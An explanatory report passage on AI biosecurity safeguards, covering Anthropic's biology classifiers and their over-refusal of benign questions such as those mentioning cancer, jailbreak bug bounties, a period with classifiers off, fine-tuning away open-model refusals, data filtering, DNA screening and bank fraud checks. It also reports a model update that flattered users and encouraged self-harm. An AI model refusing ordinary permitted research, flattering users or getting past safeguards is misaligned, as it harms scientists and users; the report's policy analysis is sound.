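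The evidence for restrictions was also stronger than it had been for Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 would help an attacker. By August 2026, it said its assessments showed that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift. This evidence still came only from tests and written work, since nobody had used the model to make a weapon.

In February, Anthropic doubted whether classifiers for new kinds of weapons would be worth the harm to medical research. The fallback partly addresses this concern, because researchers whose questions are blocked still get an answer from a good, though less capable, model. They lose the most on hard problems, where AI could also contribute most to medicine.

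pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reports that Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist at the Jackson Laboratory, complained that the classifier treated the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a similar problem earlier in the year.

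When it launched the model, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure covers all subjects and users, and most users were presumably not asking about biology, so the share for a biologist could have been close to 100%.

Anthropic had expected the frustration. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) explains that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. That is a reasonable defence of a temporary measure, but biologists bore most of the burden of a release that mainly benefited other people.

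The August update narrowed the classifier. Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%, and users could expect far fewer interruptions when asking about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork.

Some of the remaining fallbacks are intentional, so the 85% fall in fallbacks does not exactly measure the fall in false positives. Fable 5 still passes questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, now Opus 5. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed from a toxic component of snake venom. Similar work today would probably trigger the classifier at several stages.

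Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement does not include the percentage caught. Outsiders therefore know roughly how much less the classifier interferes, but not how much less protection it provides.

The restrictions continue on the newest public model, Fable 5.2, which Anthropic does not recommend for professional biology or drug development. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a block even if the user's own message is harmless. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, users pay for biology requests that the classifiers block before the model answers. Anthropic says that charging for them discourages coordinated attacks and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives,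 but some scientists still pay for requests that are blocked by mistake.

### Bug bounties

Anthropic runs a bug bounty in which it gives approved outside testers free access to a model and eight harmful biology questions that its classifiers would normally block. Testers who get informative answers can earn up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and smaller amounts for less general ones. An average of more than 100 people a month took part between May 2025 and February 2026.

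Bounties help companies find weaknesses their own staff have not thought of, and give people who discover a jailbreak a reason to report it instead of selling it. They don't attract people who expect to earn more elsewhere, so Anthropic also pays firms to look for jailbreaks on criminal markets. A test with eight questions covers only part of a subject, and an automatic grader decides whether the answers are informative. The testers sign confidentiality agreements, so outsiders learn about the results mainly from Anthropic.

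As of February, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak against these classifiers that had become public since their launch. Testers had found some privately, and most seemed to make the model's answers worse. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. It had originally aimed to respond within days or weeks, partly by having a model generate many variants of each new attack and training the classifier on them.

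Anthropic had also predicted that effective, publicly known jailbreaks would exist on at most 10% to 20% of days. The company expects that a beginner making a biological weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that stopped working after a day would be of limited use to them.

One of the most important assumptions behind the safeguards is that someone building a weapon would need extended help from a chatbot. This may be wrong, because someone might get a detailed plan in one sitting and carry it out without further help. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't settle the question and would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations were enough. Active Site's trial offers some support for the assumption, since most novices with constant access to chatbots still failed. But the trial used weaker models and does not show what a trained person could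 do with one good plan.

The results from outside testers that Anthropic published with Fable 5 mostly concern cybersecurity. Anthropic reports that testers in a bounty found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. These results are encouraging about the general method, but they are only indirect evidence about biology, because a cybersecurity classifier has different rules and training examples from a biology classifier.

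### Keeping the model from being stolen

Classifiers protect a model only while its developer runs it. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copied them could run it without any classifiers. Anthropic therefore limits how quickly data can leave its systems, requires two people to authorise sensitive actions, and controls what software its staff can install.

These measures should stop most criminals, but Anthropic does not claim that they would stop sophisticated insiders or state-backed attackers. These groups are the most capable of stealing a model, and probably also the most capable of using it to develop a weapon. They may also need it less, since a state can employ its own scientists.

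### Verifying scientists

Trusted access lets a company keep strict rules for the public while giving vetted users more freedom. In 2025, Anthropic began exempting some organisations from certain classifiers after checking that they were legitimate, had basic security and had followed Anthropic's rules. By February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other people had them. Anthropic also offers models without the classifiers to users with US security clearances, on isolated government networks.

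Exemptions originally covered whole organisations. Since November 2025, Anthropic has limited them at large organisations to employees who can show they need one. This leaves fewer exempt accounts that an attacker could steal or misuse, but it requires more paperwork.

In August 2026, Anthropic still limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, but it had enrolled the first participants in a programme, developed with the US government, that gives life scientists access to its most capable models. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives professionals looser biology safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the newest model as available to vetted organisations through such programmes.

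Verification works well against people who pretend to be scientists, but much less well against real scientists with bad intentions. The American biodefence researcher whom investigators held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters would probably have passed any check of identity and employer. Anthropic therefore continues to monitor exempted users, looks for leaked access keys, and can turn the classifiers back on if it suspects misuse.

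Verification can also favour established institutions. A pharmaceutical company can prove its identity and pass a security review more easily than a new laboratory in a poor country, even if their work is equally valuable. A developer that wants to help medical research broadly would have to make the checks affordable for small laboratories without making them easy to cheat.

### Eleven months with the classifiers off

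From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models' answers. This is the most serious failure the company has disclosed, and it did not involve a jailbreak. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's August *Risk Report*.

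A setting intended for internal use had switched off the classifiers' blocking and logging, so the usual reviewers received no record of what the classifiers would have caught. Many of the outside firms that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the kind of attacker the classifiers were built to stop.

When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another Claude model search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate red-teaming, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found a handful that might be dual use but no clear misuse, and Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk.

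The search is reasonable evidence that misuse was uncommon, but weak evidence that there was none. Red-teamers ask dangerous questions as part of their job, so genuine misuse would be hardest to recognise among their conversations, and staff read only 30 of those 378 conversations. If three of the 378 had been malicious, a random sample of 30 would have missed all three about 78% of the time. The search also depended on the model flagging the right conversations.

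In a separate incident, a few contractors obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the models included Claude Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. The Next Web reports that Anthropic learned of the access only through an outside tip, then closed it within 90 minutes.

Both incidents show that even an accurate classifier is little help when it is not running. Anthropic already sent identical test requests to its own service and to the cloud companies that host its models, to check that each blocked the same content. But it had not considered the contractor platforms in its February *Risk Report*. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low", and says other gaps of this kind are more likely than it had thought.

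### Privacy and independent checks

Developers must store conversations to run safeguards that look for patterns across them. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. A drug company may reasonably object to having details of an unpatented molecule stored on another company's computers.

Anthropic replies that it will not train models on the conversations it keeps, that it records every time a person views them, and that it deletes nearly all of them after 30 days. The policy also closes a gap that one of the platforms in Anthropic's biology cases had exploited by using a service that kept no records. But customers have to trust Anthropic to follow its own rules, and an attacker who broke in would find a month of conversations instead of none.

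Customers and the public face a similar problem with the safeguards as a whole. Anthropic, which earns money from releasing models, sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, builds the classifiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can demand an outside review of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

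Anthropic also changed its second biology threshold, which concerns new weapons, as its models improved. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may already significantly help the relevant attackers but do not meet the new definition.

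The change may have made the threshold more precise, since even a good textbook could "significantly help". But Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), worries that the new wording covers only one way a model could be dangerous. He accepts that a company must sometimes relax its rules, but thinks it should need much stronger reasons for doing so, particularly when a model is about to cross the threshold. He also thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made sensible release decisions so far, and wants the trust to request an outside review next time.

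Anthropic restricted Fable 5 far beyond what its old rules required for known weapons, and it published failures it didn't have to reveal. American and British government researchers have also tested its classifiers. These are real checks, but the company still chooses what the testers see and what the public reads. An outside reviewer with access to the unredacted evidence could judge whether the remaining risk is "low".

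### How other developers compare

Several developers added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons, according to a 2026 safety report cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*. A review by Anthropic found that every safety policy leading developers had published by July 2025 mentioned biological risk.

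OpenAI's main threshold, like Anthropic's, concerns help for people with limited training who want to make a known weapon, but OpenAI measures that help against the tools of 2021. It first applied its stronger safeguards to ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, also as a precaution. These included a fast classifier that picked out conversations about biology and a slower model that judged whether they were dangerous. This saves computing because most conversations never reach the slower model, but that model can't check anything the classifier misses. OpenAI also announced a special access programme for vetted life scientists that year.

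Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". Its 2025 policy sets one at the point where a model gives people with low or moderate resources enough help to cause severe additional harm. The company also runs tests that should give a warning well before a model reaches that point. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the warning for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in August 2025. These warnings serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's rule about models that are not clearly below the threshold.

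xAI, now SpaceXAI, adopted a more measurable target in its 2025 policy, under which its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Outsiders could in principle check such a target, but the result would depend on which requests they chose. It also permits about the same miss rate as the invented classifier above, which would be little comfort if the answers that got through all went to one person with a working jailbreak.

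Meta's 2025 policy relied more on deciding whether to release a model at all. Meta said it would keep internal any model that could significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and would stop developing any model that could uniquely enable such an attack until it had reduced the danger. The release decision is especially important for Meta because it has often let people download its models.

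## Downloadable models and safeguards outside the chatbot

Most of Anthropic's safeguards work only while Anthropic runs the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see the conversations or ban the user. The remaining protections are whatever the developer left out of the model before release and checks by others, such as companies that sell DNA and banks that transfer money.

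### Why the safeguards stay behind

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can publish a classifier alongside an open-weight model, but users don't have to run it. Refusals come with the download because they are trained into the model, but users can undo that training through fine-tuning, which is further training on new examples. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. In the fraud tests by Mai and colleagues, two open-weight models without safeguards produced ready-to-use material about four times as often as the tested models did overall.

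Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than three million times a month.

If the public had been able to download Amazon's model, people could also have avoided the fixes Amazon made after the weapons trial by Gupta and colleagues. They could have run it without the updated filter, undone the extra training or kept using the earlier copy.

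Developers and hosting companies still have some control over open models. The most capable ones need far more memory than an ordinary computer has, so many people use them through a hosting company, which can check its customers and add filters. Developers can also release a model in stages, as Casper and colleagues suggest, offering it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The developer can then decide not to publish them if problems appear, though a few months of ordinary use may not reveal rare misuse.

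### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap between open (downloadable) and closed models by finding when a closed model first reached the best open model's current score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its level on an index of general ability 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

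Such figures may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated that they were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions can end up in a model's training data.

The results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo also show a gap that varies with the test:

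| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo | Best closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (public, software) | 77.9 | 74.2 | 75.2 |
| Amazon's private software test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 85.3 |
| Terminal-Bench Science (public) | 35.7 | 21.3 | 70.2 |

Kimi beat every closed model in the comparison on the public software test, but in science it scored about half as high as the best closed model. It still did far better in science than Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 9.0 and was the model Anthropic first used to answer the biology questions it blocked on Fable 5.

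The comparison with Fable 5 matters most for biology, because Anthropic restricts that model's answers on the subject. By Raschka's figures, Ergo is roughly level with Fable 5 in general ability, and Kimi is ahead. If biological ability rises with general ability, anyone can now download a model about as capable in biology as Fable 5. The science scores suggest that open models may be further behind in biology, but only tests of biological ability could show how far.

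Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and found that it still fell short of o3, its closed model at the time. This is a better test than questioning the released version because it accounts for how users might modify the model later.

Other makers' disclosures have been less informative. Meta's April 2025 model card for Llama 4 describes testing for chemical and biological risks but gives no scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering personal data and sexual content out of the training data for Beam, another open-weight model, but leaves detection tailored to individual harms for later. Casper and colleagues note that model cards often omit how much data a developer filtered, which makes it hard to compare companies' filtering.

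### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that a user cannot simply switch off. For the main experiment in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without dual-use biology. The models had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than the leading open models have.

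The filter first searched every document for terms from a long list. About 8% of the documents contained at least two of the terms, and the strictest version of the filter removed all of those documents. In a less strict version, a classifier then checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones, which roughly halved the share removed from that phase. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

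O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a harder version in which the model could not compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

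The filtered models showed no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, reading and common sense. However, the researchers left virology and medical genetics out of the general-knowledge test because those subjects overlapped too much with the filtered material. The experiment therefore shows that filtering did not harm the models' knowledge of history or law, but it did not measure how much legitimate virology knowledge they lost, which would matter most to a vaccine researcher.

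The filtering was also much harder to undo than earlier safeguards, which usually fail within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. Still, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one such attempt costs about $50. The attacker would also need suitable text and the skill to train a model, which are probably the larger obstacles.

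The filtered models still did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in such cases because someone who can find the passage can read it, although a beginner may find a research paper and still need a chatbot to explain it. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, largely stopped models from using supplied passages. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together.

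### What the 2026 experiments added

Small models are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so two teams used medicine as a harmless stand-in. One of them, Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens about medicine from the training data instead of whole documents. This preserved more knowledge of neighbouring biology for the same loss of medical knowledge, because a mostly harmless document may contain only a few sentences that need removing.

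The effect of filtering grew with the size of the model. The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, was only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents was much less effective, matching an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computing. The largest filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects. It also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered model did, although some researchers had worried that a model needs to understand a subject to recognise what it should refuse.

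Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering. At intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to make the model worse at predicting medical text. Restoring the medical performance of a model with a billion weights then took 2.1 million tokens of medical text, compared with 0.1 million after filtering alone. General ability fell only slightly, but performance in biology fell somewhat more than with filtering alone.

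A twentyfold improvement is impressive, but 2.1 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had trained on. Filtering alone also looks far weaker here than in the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, probably in part because the two studies used different measures. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, while Glarou and Jaggi tested how well the model predicted medical prose, which can improve as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style.

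Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from proteins instead of text. Scientists use these models to predict how a mutation will change a protein, and developers usually publish the weights. As a precaution, the developers of the open version of ESM3, a protein model, left many viral proteins out of its training data. The developers of Evo 2, which learns from DNA, likewise left out the genomes of many viruses. When Maiwald and colleagues did the same, their models became worse at predicting viral proteins and stayed about as good at predicting others. The effect was again stronger in larger models, but most of it came from one family of viruses, so the average is a poor guide to the effect on other families.

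Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with three billion weights, this cost $47 to $79 in computing. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it might be much higher for a very large model, but nobody has tested filtering at the scale of Kimi or Ergo.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that a model trained without any harmful data may still learn it quickly during fine-tuning, depending on how the model's weights are arranged. In tests on the *Deep Ignorance* models, rearranging one model's weights changed which model was slower to retrain, without removing any data or changing the model's answers. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model will be hard to retrain just because harmful data was left out of its training.

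Filtering seems to work best on broad subjects. Casper and colleagues found that it had been less successful against narrow scientific topics and general behaviors such as toxicity, and that one attempt to filter gpt-oss had been ineffective. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar conclusion about broad subjects. This is a problem in biology, where a developer would want to remove a few dangerous topics but keep medical knowledge.

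On this evidence, filtering is worth doing because it costs little and makes a released model less useful to people who cannot retrain it. It will not stop a skilled group, and one skilled person can share a retrained model with people who cannot make their own.

### The argument over open release

Businesses value open models for their price and control. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Augusto Marietti, who runs the software company Kong, said that use of open models surged over the past quarter because flagship models were too expensive. Amazon says customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. A drug company that runs a model on its own hardware also avoids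 Anthropic's 30-day storage of conversations.

Open models also benefit researchers. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek's R1, whose release let independent scientists study the safety of a model close to the best of its time. They also credit open models with spreading power over AI more widely. Defenders can use open models without permission, which would help a public health laboratory if its questions about an outbreak triggered a company's classifier.

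Maiwald and colleagues warn that without better safeguards, open models may keep spreading the dual-use abilities of closed models within months of the closed models' release. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know that the most powerful American models are being reviewed for serious national security risks. Bettelheim and Owens also report that researchers at several universities have warned that developers often release specialised biology models without basic safety assessments.

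These positions are partly compatible. Mozilla's routine tasks don't require advanced virology, so a well-filtered open model would keep most of the advantages that businesses describe. The main conflict is over biology, where filtering would deprive scientists of abilities they could use for good. A government could require safety tests before release without banning open models, but it would have little influence over models from other countries.

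If open models are three to six months behind closed ones, restricting a closed model delays the spread of its abilities by about that long. The delay helps most if governments and companies use that time to strengthen checks that work regardless of which model a person has used.

### Screening DNA orders

Building a virus from its genetic sequence requires physical DNA, which laboratories usually order from specialised companies. Many of these companies compare each order with databases of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check that the customer is a genuine researcher. Staff then review suspicious orders. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, commit to screening orders and customers. The group estimates that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

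Much of this screening has been voluntary. A 2024 American framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from companies that screen, but it did not bind private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The British government published voluntary guidance for companies in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed binding rules as part of its Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states to take effect.

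Voluntary screening puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for the checks and may lose impatient customers to competitors. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage within a country, though DNA is easy to ship across borders.

The university researchers cited by Bettelheim and Owens warned that AI models can produce genetic sequences that DNA screening software misses. A team led by Microsoft tested this on computers and reported in *Science* in October 2025 that several screening tools missed many AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. After software updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins, so it is unknown how many would have worked. DNA screening does not protect against ordinary chemical poisons.

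### Stopping the payment

Fraudsters eventually need the victim's money, so a bank can interrupt a scam without knowing who or what wrote the messages. A bank had interrupted one aimed at the retired doctor who later took part in the Reuters phishing experiment.

Britain has some of the strictest rules. Since October 2024, banks and payment companies have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost, which gives the recipient's bank a reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. Banks may also hold a suspicious payment for up to four business days to contact the customer or the police.

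In the first three months of the reimbursement rules, victims got back 86% of the money lost in the cases the rules covered, according to the British payments regulator. In 2023, under a mostly voluntary system, the share was about two-thirds, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same cases. Reimbursement mainly moves the loss from victims to banks, so it does not show that fraud fell. The industry body UK Finance recorded 20% fewer cases of this kind in 2024, but only 2% less money lost. The rules applied for less than three months of that year, so they cannot explain most of the fall in cases.

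Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it does not. This helps against a fraudster posing as a known company, but less in a romance scam, where the victim has had weeks to learn to trust the fraudster and may willingly send money to a stranger's account. Delaying a payment also helps less if the victim spends the delay talking to the fraudster.

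American law gives these victims less protection. Banks must generally refund transfers a customer did not authorise, but not those a fraudster persuaded the customer to make.

American telephone companies must attach a digital signature to many calls, which helps the recipient's company tell whether the caller has the right to use the displayed number. This makes it harder to imitate a bank's number, but a fraudster calling from their own number can still pass the check. In February 2024, the US communications regulator ruled that robocalls with AI-generated voices need the recipient's consent. The ruling lets the authorities punish callers they can identify, although a criminal who clones a relative's voice is already breaking more serious laws.

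The AI-run dating apps would have escaped most of these checks. Their users bought virtual coins in the apps, and the British reimbursement rules cover bank transfers, not card payments. The purchases would have looked to a bank much like spending on a game.
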